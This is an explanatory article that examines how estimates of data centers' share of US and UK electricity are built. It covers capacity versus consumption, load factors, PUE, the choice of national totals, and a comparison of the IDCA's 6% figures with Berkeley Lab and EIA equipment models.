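# The share of US and UK electricity used by data centers

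## What 6% of a country's electricity means

Data centers use about 6% of the electricity in both the United States and the United Kingdom, according to a May 2026 report by the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body. The IDCA put the worldwide total at 67.7 gigawatts.

This percentage is the electricity that data centers used in a year divided by the country's total electricity. To get the first number, an analyst has to decide what counts as a data center and then, in most cases, estimate how much electricity those sites used. For the second, the analyst has to choose among several official totals, which differ by more than one might expect.

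### What counts as a data center

A data center is a building or room that houses servers (computers that do work for other computers over a network), storage devices and the network equipment that connects them. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the room needs cooling, and most sites also have batteries and diesel generators in case the grid fails. Roughly half or more of the electricity goes to the computing equipment and most of the rest to cooling, according to *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress.

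Analysts usually sort data centers by who owns the building and who owns the computers inside. An enterprise data center belongs to an organisation that runs it for its own computing. In a colocation data center, an operator rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own equipment. Some operators also manage the equipment for the customer, which is called managed hosting. A hyperscale data center is a very large facility run by or for a major cloud or AI company. The Congressional Research Service reports an industry rule of thumb that a hyperscale data center has at least 5,000 servers, at least 10,000 square feet of floor space and a power rating above 100 megawatts, which is about as much power as 80,000 American households use.

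These kinds overlap, because "colocation" describes a business arrangement and "hyperscale" describes a size. Cloud companies develop some hyperscale sites themselves, and specialist colocation operators build others for them, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Adding a list of colocation sites to a list of hyperscale sites therefore risks counting some buildings twice. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), lists AI data centers as a further kind, and many of those are also hyperscale.

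There is "no universally agreed definition" of a data center, according to *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020* (Shah, 2026), an official statistical article from the UK's energy department. A 2007 US law counts any facility that primarily contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, whether it stands alone or occupies part of a larger structure. Under that definition, a server room on one floor of an office building can count. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity system, counts only dedicated facilities, not servers inside other commercial buildings. Shah's estimates exclude enterprise data centers. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, includes enterprise data centers but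 excludes cryptocurrency mining, which also uses buildings full of computers.

The definitions probably vary in part because they serve different purposes. Grid operators need to know about large new connections, while lawmakers concerned with energy efficiency have reason to cover any room with its own cooling. Official business statistics do not provide a common definition either. Data centers have no industrial classification of their own in the UK, as Clark and colleagues point out, and the national energy statistics count their electricity under "post and telecommunications".

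The estimated share depends on which buildings are counted as data centers. Hyperscale and colocation buildings held 74% of US servers in 2023, according to an earlier Berkeley Lab study cited by the Congressional Research Service. An estimate limited to those buildings would leave out about a quarter of the servers, but not necessarily a quarter of the electricity, because servers use very different amounts of power.

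### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power equal to 1,000 megawatts (MW), or a million kilowatts. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy equal to a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household bills. National annual totals are usually given in TWh. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws a constant 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, in a year.

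Developers and grid companies tend to describe data centers by their capacity, the most power a facility can draw. Smith and colleagues distinguish two kinds of capacity. Nameplate capacity is the computing load that the site's electrical systems can serve. Grid interconnection capacity is the maximum power that the operator requests from the utility, which covers the computers, cooling, and a design margin.

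Data centers usually draw much less power than their capacity allows. Operators install spare equipment so that a failure or repair does not interrupt service. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around 50% of their interconnection capacity on average, but warn that the evidence is limited. Demand also grows slowly at new sites. NESO told a UK parliamentary committee that, according to the industry, demand at a data center takes an average of seven years to build up after connection, and that larger facilities may never reach their full connection capacity.

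The ratio of average draw to capacity is the load factor. It converts a capacity figure into annual energy:

annual TWh = capacity in GW × load factor × 8.76

Take an invented country that uses 100 TWh of electricity a year and has 1 GW of data center capacity.

| Load factor | Average draw | Electricity used in a year | Share of the country's 100 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 GW | 8.76 TWh | 8.8% |
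| 60% | 0.60 GW | 5.26 TWh | 5.3% |
| 35% | 0.35 GW | 3.07 TWh | 3.1% |

Every row describes the same buildings. An analyst who mistakes capacity for draw gets the share in the first row, which is almost three times too high if the true load factor is 35%. The IDCA's worldwide total could be misread this way. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* presents the 67.7 GW as capacity, and an actual draw of 67.7 GW would amount to far more electricity.

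According to the Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the giant data centers that developers proposed between 2021 and 2025 would use 33.5% of North America's electricity if companies built them all and used them fully. The institute, which advises the data center industry, thinks it realistic that only a quarter of the planned power will materialise, which would reduce the share to 8.4%.

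Experts disagree about the right load factor. The consultancy E3 assumed 86% when it converted estimates of US energy use into capacity in *Load Growth Is Here to Stay but Are Data Centers* (2024). At 86%, 100 TWh a year corresponds to 13.3 GW of data centers, compared with 22.8 GW at Smith and colleagues' 50%. A NESO forecast for 2030 pairs 5.2 GW of British capacity with just over 20 TWh a year, which implies a load factor of about 44%.

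Part of the disagreement may be over what "load factor" means. Grid engineers often use it to mean a site's average draw divided by its own highest draw. By that definition, a data center that runs steadily has a high load factor even if it never comes near the capacity of its connection.

### From the computers to the whole building

Some figures cover only the computing equipment, and these need a second conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. Suppose the hypothetical 1 GW above was computing capacity alone, with a load factor of 60%. The computers then draw 0.60 GW on average. If cooling and power supply losses take another 0.18 GW, the whole facility draws 0.78 GW, and its PUE is 0.78 ÷ 0.60 = 1.3. Its annual use is then 6.83 TWh instead of 5.26 TWh.

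A PUE of 1 would mean that every unit of electricity reached the computers. Small data centers have much higher PUEs than large ones, and the Congressional Research Service gives 2 as typical for a data center of less than 150 square feet. PUE measures only overhead, not how much useful work the computers do.

### The national total underneath

The UK publishes at least four electricity totals that could be used as the denominator. Three are in *Chapter 5* of the Digest of UK Energy Statistics, the government's annual compendium (Martin, 2026). In 2025 the UK generated 293.6 TWh. It also imported 29.7 TWh more than it exported, and total demand was 323.0 TWh. Final consumption, the part that reached end users, was 275.5 TWh. The difference is electricity that power stations and fuel industries used themselves, plus losses in the wires. The fourth total, from Shah, is the 249.2 TWh that customers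 in Great Britain took from the grid in 2024. It is the smallest partly because it excludes Northern Ireland and the electricity that factories and other sites generate for their own use.

Data centers' share of electricity depends on the total it is measured against. The shares below assume that UK data centers use 10 TWh a year (an invented round number), all of it in Great Britain.

| National total | TWh | Share taken by 10 TWh |
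|---|---|---|
| Total demand, UK, 2025 | 323.0 | 3.1% |
| Generation, UK, 2025 | 293.6 | 3.4% |
| Final consumption, UK, 2025 | 275.5 | 3.6% |
| Taken from the grid, Great Britain, 2024 | 249.2 | 4.0% |

The choice can raise a British share by about 30%, which is enough to turn 3% into about 4%, but not into 6%.

The totals are closer together in the United States. Power plants of at least 1 MW generated 4,429 TWh in 2025 and utilities sold 4,058 TWh to customers, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. The difference includes losses in the wires and electricity that customers generate and use themselves. Total consumption, which adds that self-generated power to sales, was about 4,200 TWh, according to the EIA's *Use of electricity*. A data center share of 6.0% of US generation equals 6.5% of US sales.

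Imports complicate comparisons between the two countries. The UK meets part of its total demand with imports, so data centers' share of generation there is slightly higher than their share of total demand, but slightly lower than their share of final consumption. The US generates more electricity than its customers consume, so data centers' share of generation there is slightly lower than their share of consumption.

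Not every publisher is clear about which total it has used. Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) gives its denominator in the title, and its notes add that the data-center figure includes cooling. Press accounts of the IDCA report are less precise. *UK and US data centres now consume around 6% of national electricity*, from the IET, a professional body for engineers, refers to each country's "electricity supply". Computer Weekly describes the IDCA's national shares in different places as shares of electricity supply, use and generation.

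Electricity that data centers generate on site can be missing from both the numerator and the denominator of their share. Suppose data centers take 6 TWh of the 100 TWh that a country's grid delivers, and generate another 2 TWh with their own gas turbines. Their share is 6% if only grid electricity is counted, but 7.8% (8 of 102 TWh) if the turbines are included. Estimates based on server counts include on-site generation in the numerator because they count machines regardless of power source, while estimates based on grid meters leave it out.

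Self-generation by industrial and commercial sites of all kinds, including data centers, supplied only about 3.3% of the electricity the US consumed in 2025, according to the EIA. It may become more important for data centers in particular. Smith and colleagues note that some may operate without a grid connection, and the UK government plans to let "exceptionally strategic" sites run generators such as gas turbines while they wait for a connection. *Improvements to electricity supply and consumption statistics (Energy Trends table 5.2)* (Martin, 2026) describes UK tables that already show consumption from the public network separately from consumption supplied by other generators.

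### Five ways to estimate the share

An industry tally, such as the IDCA's, combines figures from governments, international agencies, developers and operators into national totals. For an equipment model, analysts use manufacturers' shipments to estimate the number of servers and other devices in use, then multiply by the average power of each device and by PUE. For a site count, researchers list individual data centers with their capacities and apply a load factor to convert capacity to energy. A meter-based estimate adds up readings from electricity meters that statisticians have matched to known data centers. It needs no assumption about load factor or PUE, but it misses any site the statisticians don't know about. In an operator survey, a government or research body asks companies how much electricity their data centers used, and the quality of the result depends on how many reply.

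## The International Data Center Authority's tally

The IDCA writes standards for data centers and trains people to run them. It is based in Derwood, Maryland, and offers audits, consulting, courses and memberships, according to its MapQuest business listing. Training seems to be a large part of the business. Mission Critical, a trade magazine, describes the IDCA's public, in-house and online courses for data center professionals. Training Industry reports that the IDCA brought in Global Knowledge because demand for its certified courses was stretching its resources. In November 2025 iMasons, an association for people who work in digital infrastructure, chose the IDCA as its source of certification and education.

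The IET calls the IDCA a think tank, which leaves out its commercial ties to the industry it studies. In an interview with the IDCA, Rich Banta of Lifeline, a data center operator, said that customers were almost demanding some measure of the quality of Lifeline's services, and that the IDCA's standards supplied one. The IDCA's 2025 report on the digital economy lists Banta as the organisation's chief technical officer. It is unclear whether such ties would raise or lower an estimate of electricity use, since a large total makes the industry look important but also gives opponents of new data centers an argument.

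The IDCA's *Global Data Center Report (2026)* is free and names five contributors: Mehdi Paryavi, the chairman and chief executive; Roger Strukhoff, the chief research officer; and three advisers, Peter Gross, Mark Thiele and Greg Sly. The IDCA's researchers scan public reports from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, and from the World Bank, the United Nations and government agencies in the US, the EU and elsewhere. They add their own research and private information from governments, large data center and cloud operators, developers and investors.

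The IDCA does not say in the executive summary or the overview of national figures which source each country's number comes from, or what it does when two sources disagree. None of the report's fifteen chapter titles mentions method, though any of the chapters could describe it. The sources probably do not all measure the same thing. Statistical agencies usually publish energy use and developers usually publish capacity, so anyone who combines the two has to convert one into the other.

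### The figures and what they imply

The IDCA gives each country's data center "footprint" in gigawatts, with a percentage of national electricity beside it. The table converts the gigawatts to annual energy by assuming that data centers draw that much power all year (1 GW for a year is 8.76 TWh). Dividing this energy by the IDCA's percentage gives roughly the national electricity total that the IDCA must have used.

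| | IDCA figure, GW | TWh a year at constant draw | IDCA share of electricity | Implied total, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 67.7 | 593 | 2% | 29,700 |
| United States | 29.2 | 256 | 6% | 4,260 |
| China | 8.5 | 74 | 0.8% | 9,300 |
| Germany | 5.5 | 48 | 9.5% | 510 |
| United Kingdom | 2.0 | 17.5 | 5.8% | 300 |
| Japan | 1.7 | 14.9 | 1.5% | 990 |

The five countries account for 69% of the world total, and the US alone for 43%. By region, the IDCA puts 31.2 GW in the Americas, 18.5 GW in Europe, 16.7 GW in Asia and the Pacific, 0.86 GW in the Middle East and 0.52 GW in Africa.

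The implied totals look reasonable for both countries. The US total of 4,260 TWh is close to the 4,200 TWh the EIA gives for national consumption in 2025. For the UK, 17.5 TWh is 6.0% of the electricity generated in 2025, 5.4% of total demand and 6.4% of final consumption. The share of generation is closest to the IDCA's 5.8%, and the difference could come from rounding, since 1.95 GW would give 5.8%. Press accounts then rounded 5.8% up. Energy Central, a power industry news site, links to a Guardian story of 13 May whose headline gives 6% for both countries.

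The IDCA's national total for the UK is not unusually small, so if 5.8% is too high, the error is in the 2.0 GW figure for data centers.

The assumption of constant draw also needs checking, because Computer Weekly describes the same gigawatts as capacity. The IDCA's later figures show that it treats them as average draw. *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reported on 15 July that an IDCA study released that day put data center use at 256 TWh in the US and 74.4 TWh in China. Multiplying the May figures of 29.2 GW and 8.5 GW by 8.76 gives 255.8 TWh and 74.5 TWh. The US share was again 6%. The July study may have contained new material, but these totals are the May figures in different units and should not count as a second estimate.

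The IDCA's "headroom" figures also suggest that it didn't apply a load factor to the gigawatts. Headroom is its estimate of how many more gigawatts of data centers a country could take without much new generation. Computer Weekly lists 58.9 GW for China and 5.5 GW for Japan, and reports that the IDCA treats 6.25% of national electricity as an effective cap. If 8.5 GW is 0.8% of China's electricity, the country's average draw is about 1,060 GW. The cap is then 66 GW, and subtracting the 8.5 GW already in use leaves 58 GW. The same steps give 5.4 GW for Japan. Both results match the IDCA's to within rounding, which would be unlikely if it had applied a load factor first.

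### Is the UK's 2.0 GW really consumption?

This shows how the IDCA uses its gigawatt figures, but not where it got them. If a source gave a country's capacity and the IDCA treated it as average power draw, its TWh figure and percentage would both be too high.

The IDCA may have treated the UK's data center capacity as consumption. Clark and colleagues put that capacity at about 2 GW, the same number the IDCA gives for consumption. They put actual consumption at about 2.5% of the UK's electricity, less than half the IDCA's share.

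The whole gap between 2.5% and 5.8% could come from treating capacity as if data centers used all of it all the time. In 2025, 2.5% of UK electricity was between 7.3 and 8.1 TWh, depending on whether the percentage is of generation or total demand. Sites with 2 GW of capacity would use that much at a load factor (average use as a share of capacity) of 42% to 46%. NESO's forecast for 2030 implies about 44%, and Smith and colleagues' rough average for the US is 50%.

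This inference rests on two matching numbers, and round numbers match by chance fairly often. The IDCA may instead have started from a wider set of buildings, including small server rooms, and arrived at 2.0 GW of actual draw. But that wider set would have to use more than twice the estimate that Clark and colleagues cite. Official statistics from electricity meters in Great Britain put the share lower still, at about 2%.

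The IDCA can't have made the same mistake everywhere. Electronics360's *Tracking data center capacity growth* (2025) cites IEA statistics that put the world's installed data center capacity at an estimated 114 GW in 2025 and data centers' electricity use at about 485 TWh, an average draw of 55 GW. The IDCA's world total of 67.7 GW is far below that capacity and moderately above that draw. Its 593 TWh is also above the 447 TWh that the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) gives for 2025, and slightly above Gartner's forecast of 565 TWh for 2026. A world total in this range could come from adding up national figures that are average draw for most countries and capacity for a few.

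### A second set of national shares

The IDCA's report also seems to give two different percentages for the UK. Computer Weekly quotes 5.8% in its summary of the largest markets, but later in the article it describes a league table from the same report that lists the UK's share as 3.6%.

| | Share beside the GW figure | Share in the league table |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6% | 6% |
| China | 0.8% | 0.8% |
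| Germany | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Japan | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Different denominators alone can't explain the gap between 5.8% and 3.6%, so the estimates of data centers' electricity use must also differ. The first percentage is 61% higher than the second, but the largest UK electricity total for 2025 (total demand) is only about 17% higher than the smallest (final consumption). If the UK's total electricity is 300 TWh, as the first percentage implies, then 3.6% is about 11 TWh a year, or an average draw of 1.2 GW.

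Older data doesn't seem to explain the league table's figures. The IDCA states that it has raised its estimate for China by "a couple of gigawatts" since 2025, so a table from before the latest growth should show China at around 0.6%, but this one shows 0.8%. Leaving out small server rooms wouldn't explain the figures either. The IDCA argues that such rooms raise its estimates for both the US and Germany, but only Germany's share is lower in the table.

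The figures for other countries are inconsistent too. The IDCA's text puts Switzerland above 9%, but Switzerland is missing from Computer Weekly's top ten, where the tenth country has 6%. Lithuania is approaching 9% in the text but has 11.1% in the table, second only to Singapore's 19.5%.

Unless Computer Weekly misread the table, the IDCA has published two figures for the UK share that can't both be right for the same year and the same buildings. The lower one is closer to the British government's estimate. The US share is 6% in both sets of figures, so this problem doesn't affect it.

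### Small server rooms

The IDCA acknowledges that its figures for the US and several other countries are higher than some traditional estimates. It attributes the difference to room-sized data centers in small and medium-sized businesses, and says these data centers are numerous and inefficient. For Germany, it points to the *Mittelstand*, family-owned mid-sized companies, many of which still run their own servers.

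Small rooms use more electricity for the same computing equipment. If a company's servers draw 100 kilowatts, the total draw is 130 kilowatts in a large building with a PUE of 1.3, and 200 kilowatts in a very small room, where a PUE of 2 is typical. Moving the servers from the large building to the small room raises consumption by 54%.

These rooms are also easy to miss. A list of sites compiled from planning applications and company announcements will not include a cupboard of servers behind a dentist's reception desk. The cupboard usually shares a meter with the lights, so a meter-based estimate will also omit it.

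An equipment model is much less likely to miss small server rooms, because it includes servers wherever buyers put them. The analyst could still underestimate the cooling in those rooms, or assume that companies scrap old servers sooner than they do. But small rooms are a weaker explanation for a gap between the IDCA's figure and the estimate from an equipment model that includes enterprise data centers, such as Smith and colleagues'.

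To explain the gap between the IDCA's 17.5 TWh for the UK and Clark and colleagues' estimate of 7.3 to 8.1 TWh, small rooms would have to use 9.4 to 10.2 TWh. That is more than all the data centers in the lower estimate combined, and over 3% of the electricity the UK generates. The IDCA's overview includes no count of these rooms in the UK and no estimate of their electricity use.

The tally requires a lot of judgment, as in the case of China, where the IDCA's figure is *lower* than some traditional estimates. The IDCA explains that the government and the main vendors and utilities aren't open about energy use, that the country has substantial unused capacity, and that opinions differ widely on how much its data centers consume. The IDCA is still looking for better data.

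### Idle cloud services

The IDCA also estimates that "as much as 13 percent" of US data center consumption comes from what it calls zombie cloud containers and services. A container is a package of software that runs an application on a server. It becomes a zombie when it is left running after people stop using the application. The IDCA puts the waste at more than 3 GW and compares it to the output of three nuclear reactors.

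Thirteen percent of 29.2 GW is 3.8 GW, or 33 TWh a year, which would be about 0.8% of all US electricity. The 6% already includes this electricity, and it doesn't affect whether the 6% is right, because a data center's meter records the power that servers draw whether or not anyone needs the results.

Press accounts describe the 13% differently. Capacity's *Data centres continue to guzzle electricity* (2026) keeps the IDCA's wording, including "as much as", which makes 13% an upper limit. Energy Central omits "as much as" and reports simply 13% of consumption. Computer Weekly also begins with consumption, but then calls the 3 GW "unused but still live capacity". The IDCA means running software, but a reader could take that phrase to mean empty space or spare grid connections, which use little or no electricity.

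The overview does not explain how the IDCA measured the waste, which would be difficult to measure from outside. A cloud company can see that a customer's application is running, but often can't tell whether anyone still needs it. Many containers also share one server, so how to divide the server's electricity among them is a matter of convention. Switching off a single zombie saves very little. Large savings come when an operator removes enough of them to shut down whole servers or avoid buying new ones. The IDCA presumes that the same inefficiency exists worldwide and grows as more computing moves to the cloud.

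### Does 36% growth fit a rise from 1.7% to 2%?

According to the IDCA, the power that data centers draw worldwide has grown by 36% in two years. It also reports that their share of the world's electricity was 1.7% in 2024 and 1.9% in mid-2025, and is 2% now. At first sight these figures conflict. A share grows more slowly than data center use whenever total electricity use grows too, but the total would have had to grow very fast here:

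growth in world electricity use = 1.36 ÷ (2.0 ÷ 1.7) = 1.156

That is 15.6% in two years, or about 7.5% a year. The actual rate was around half that. World electricity demand rose by 4.3% in 2024, according to IEA data cited by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, and by 3% in 2025, according to an IEA statement quoted in Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges*. The total rise over the two years was therefore 7.4%. If data center use rose by 36% over the same period, the share should have gone from 1.7% to 2.15%.

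Rounding probably doesn't fully explain the gap. It could if the IDCA's "2 percent" means anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, but the true value is probably close to 2.0%, because the IDCA gives the two earlier shares to one decimal place and Storrow describes the share in the July study as "nearly 2 percent". Even if the starting share was 1.65%, the lowest value that rounds to 1.7%, the final share would be 2.09%.

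A difference in the periods covered is a better explanation. The 36% growth covers two years, while the shares may cover less. If the 1.7% share describes the middle of 2024 and the 2% share describes the start of 2026, they are 18 months apart. At 36% every two years, data center electricity use grows by 26% in 18 months, while world electricity use grows by about 5%. The share then rises from 1.7% to about 2.0%, and the same calculation gives 1.9% for mid-2025, as the IDCA reported. The IDCA does not give exact dates for its first and last shares, so this reconstruction is only plausible, but the growth figures need not contradict each other.

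Storrow reports that the July study put growth in 2025 at 17%. Two years of growth at that rate would total 37%, which is also consistent with the May report. Rigzone quotes an identical IEA estimate of data center growth in 2025, but the IDCA names the IEA among its sources, so the two figures may not be independent.

Capacity gives the 36% and then adds a third growth rate, reporting that the proportion of electricity used by data centers "has risen 15% worldwide in the past two years". The 15% is growth in data centers' share of electricity, not in their power. A rise in the share from 1.7% to 2.0% is an increase of about 18%. The 15% may come from unrounded shares, or from dividing the rise of 0.3 percentage points by the final share instead of the starting one. A reader who takes the 15% as growth in electricity use will think that data centers are expanding at less than half the rate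 that the IDCA reports.

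## US estimates built up from computer equipment

Since 2007, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which the US Department of Energy funds, has used equipment models to estimate US data center electricity use. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) described the full method in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, which Congress had requested. In their June 2026 update, Smith and colleagues applied the method to newer data and estimated that US data centers used about 234 TWh in 2025, or 5.6% of the country's electricity. The IDCA's figures are 256 TWh and 6%.

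### How the Berkeley Lab model works

The researchers start with server shipments, which they buy from the market research firm IDC. US buyers took around 3 million servers a year until 2016 and more than 6.5 million in 2022. The number in use changes each year as new servers arrive and old ones retire:

servers in use = last year's servers in use + shipments − retirements

No one records when servers are retired, so the researchers assume a working lifetime. Shehabi and colleagues use 4.4 years up to 2019 and lengthen it to 5.7 years by 2023, because large operators have been keeping their servers longer. If shipments were steady, that change alone would raise the number of servers in use by 30%.

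The next step is the power each server draws. A manufacturer's specification sheet gives the draw with every component at its maximum at once, which servers rarely if ever reach. For conventional servers (those not built for AI), the researchers estimate the average over a year:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Idle power is the power a server draws when it is switched on but has no work. Utilisation is a server's average workload as a share of its maximum workload.

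Estimates varied for how much power a typical new server with two processors drew at full load. Industry analysts suggested 1 kilowatt or more, one benchmark database gave about 750 watts, and another gave 600. The researchers used 600 watts because sales data showed that most buyers chose servers more like those in the database with the lower figure. The other database contained unusually powerful machines, with about three times as many cores (the units that do the computing) per processor. At 1 kilowatt, each new server of this type would have used two thirds more electricity in the model.

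AI servers usually contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. The researchers assume that these servers draw 70% of the rated power on their specification sheets when working and 20% when idle. They have measurements close to both figures. An eight-GPU server at Brookhaven National Laboratory idled at about 18% of its rated power, and servers training AI models averaged 74%.

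The method for storage and network equipment is simpler. IDC reports storage shipments in terabytes. The researchers convert these into a number of drives, then multiply by the watts per drive. They do much the same for the ports on network switches.

Shehabi and colleagues then divide the servers among nine types of facility, from network closets to hyperscale sites. The type matters because conventional servers in small rooms and companies' own data centers are idle more of the time than those at hyperscale sites. Their utilisation rises from 11% in 2014 to 20% in 2027, while hyperscale utilisation rises from 45% to 50%.

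Finally, the researchers simulated cooling and power losses to estimate the PUE of each type of facility. They defined 18 combinations of facility type and cooling system, and simulated each under 50 sets of operating conditions with weather data from 965 US stations. Small rooms have higher estimated PUEs partly because the researchers assumed that their backup power equipment passes on only 77% to 85% of the electricity it receives, compared with 90% to 99% at hyperscale sites.

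The simulations assume that everything works as designed, which Shehabi and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true. In a real data center, one air conditioner may humidify the air while another dries it. The researchers therefore adjusted the results to fit the PUEs that companies report, although companies with poor PUEs have little reason to publish them. The estimated average US PUE fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023, mainly because computing moved to larger sites.

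### From one batch of servers to terawatt-hours

Suppose companies install 100,000 new two-processor servers in 2023. By Shehabi and colleagues' values for that year, each server draws 600 watts at full load and 36% of that, or 216 watts, when idle. The table compares these servers in large sites and in small server rooms, using rounded versions of their utilisation figures.

| | Large sites | Small server rooms |
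|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 50% | 20% |
| Average power per server | 408 W | 293 W |
| Electricity for the servers, per year | 0.357 TWh | 0.256 TWh |
| PUE | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Total electricity, per year | 0.50 TWh | 0.51 TWh |

The servers use about half a terawatt-hour a year in either place, but in the small rooms they do only 40% as much work. The batch counts toward the national total until it is taken out of service. The researchers repeat the calculation for every kind of equipment and facility, then add up the results.

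### The US share from 2006 to 2025

| Year | Data center use, TWh | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 61 | 1.5% |
| 2014 | 58 | 1.5% |
| 2018 | 76 | 1.9% |
| 2023, as published in 2024 | 176 | 4.4% |
| 2023, as revised in 2026 | about 168 | 4.2% |
| 2024 | 192 | 4.7% |
| 2025 | about 234 | 5.6% |

The 2006 figures come from Brown and colleagues' 2007 report to Congress. The 58 TWh for 2014 comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Berkeley Lab Report Evaluates Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, and the share beside it is calculated. The 2018 figures and those in the first row for 2023 come from Shehabi and colleagues.

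Smith and colleagues give the 2024 total directly. The revised 2023 figure and the 2025 figure are calculated from their growth rates of 14% from 2023 to 2024 and 22% from 2024 to 2025. The 2025 share uses the EIA's total for US consumption, 4,195 TWh, as reported in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). Smith and colleagues' main shipment data stop after the third quarter of 2025, so they treat 2024 as their last historical year, and the 2025 figure is partly a forecast.

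Data centers used no more electricity in 2014 than in 2006, although they did far more computing. Companies had moved work from their own server rooms to larger, more efficient sites, and servers used less power when idle. Their electricity use began to climb in 2017, when AI servers became numerous enough to affect the total, and grew by 18% a year between 2018 and 2023.

The 2023 estimate fell from 176 to about 168 TWh, mainly because IDC had lowered its count of GPU shipments and the researchers had lowered their assumed utilisation of inference servers, which run trained AI models to answer users' requests. They had assumed 40%, but industry experts told them the true figure was probably much lower, because operators install enough servers for the busiest hours and many are lightly used the rest of the time. The new assumption rises to only 20% by 2030. An eight-GPU server rated at 10.2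 kilowatts averages 4.1 kilowatts at 40% utilisation and 3.1 kilowatts at 20%, so an assumption based on almost no measurements can change the estimated electricity use of an inference server by about a quarter.

Smith and colleagues' growth rate implies that data centers' use rose by 42 TWh in 2025, and an outside source gives this some support. *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year* (Bove, 2026) cites an IEA report that US energy demand rose by 2% in 2025 and that data centers accounted for half of the new electricity demand. If the 2% applies to electricity, total use rose by about 82 TWh and data centers' use by 41 TWh.

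The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The EIA puts the rise in US generation at 116 TWh, half of which is 58 TWh. Smith and colleagues also say that the IEA models data centers much as Berkeley Lab does, so the two could share the same mistakes.

### The Energy Information Administration's lower estimate

The EIA uses its own equipment model for the Annual Energy Outlook, its long-term projection of US energy use. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) puts servers alone at 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025. That sector, which also includes offices, shops, schools and hospitals, uses only part of US electricity, so the 7% is not comparable with the IDCA's 6% of all US electricity.

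To convert it, one needs the size of the commercial sector. US utilities sold 4,058 TWh in 2025. Industrial customers bought about 1,040 TWh of this, working back from EIA forecasts reported by Facilities Dive. Homes and commercial customers each took roughly half of the rest, which makes the commercial sector about 1,500 TWh:

7% × 1,500 TWh = 105 TWh

105 TWh ÷ 4,195 TWh = 2.5% of US electricity

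This is less than half of the IDCA's share, but it excludes the cooling and ventilation of data centers, which the EIA counts separately, and probably storage and network equipment too. In Shehabi and colleagues' estimate for 2023, servers used nearly 100 of the 176 TWh, so the total was about 1.76 times what the servers used. Applying the same ratio to the EIA's 105 TWh gives about 185 TWh, or 4.4% of US electricity. Because the EIA rounds its 7% to a whole number, the result could be anywhere from 172 to 198 TWh.

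The EIA's result is about a fifth below Smith and colleagues' 234 TWh for the same year. Both estimates include server rooms inside other commercial buildings, so those rooms don't explain the difference. The EIA publishes its inputs in *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), and comparing the two server counts would be the obvious way to look for the cause.

Smith and colleagues' figure is probably the better estimate for 2025. They built their model specifically for data centers and used shipment data available up to November 2025. The EIA's model covers every kind of commercial building out to 2050, and this edition was the first to report data center servers separately from other commercial computing.

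The lower figure has some support from EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) puts data centers at 4% to 5% of US electricity "today", using data on data center capacity in each state rather than server shipments. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPRI's estimate for 2023 was 4%, already slightly below Berkeley Lab's.

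### Why is the IDCA's figure higher?

The IDCA's estimate of 256 TWh is 45% above Shehabi and colleagues' estimate for 2023, but only 9% above Smith and colleagues' estimate for 2025. Most of the apparent disagreement between the IDCA and Berkeley Lab comes from comparing different years.

The remaining 9% difference could be due to timing. The IDCA's May 2026 figure is for current draw, while Berkeley Lab's totals are for calendar years. Smith and colleagues expect use to grow by 29% from 2025 to 2026. If each annual total represents the rate of use in the middle of its year, the rate passed the IDCA's 256 TWh a year in about November 2025 and reached 266 TWh a year at the start of 2026. That would make the IDCA's figure slightly low for early 2026.

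One can also start from the older and better-known 4.4% and ask how fast the share would have to grow to reach 6%. From the middle of 2023 to the start of 2026 is two and a half years:

(6.0 ÷ 4.4)^(1 ÷ 2.5) = 1.13

The share would have to grow by 13% a year. Total US electricity use was also rising, by about 2.4% a year, so data centers' use would have to grow by about 16% a year. This is slower than the 18% a year that Shehabi and colleagues found for 2018 to 2023, and between Smith and colleagues' rates for the next two years (14% and 22%). So a US share of 6% in early 2026 would not require unusually fast growth.

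The 29% growth expected for 2026, about 68 TWh, is harder to accept because the EIA expects sales to the whole commercial sector to grow by only 3.3% that year, or about 50 TWh (Walton 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). Data centers' use could grow by more than that if many of them generated their own power or if other commercial customers used less. Otherwise, one of the two forecasts is wrong. If Smith and colleagues' forecast is too high, the rate at the start of 2026 was below 266 TWh, and the IDCA's figure looks somewhat high instead of slightly low.

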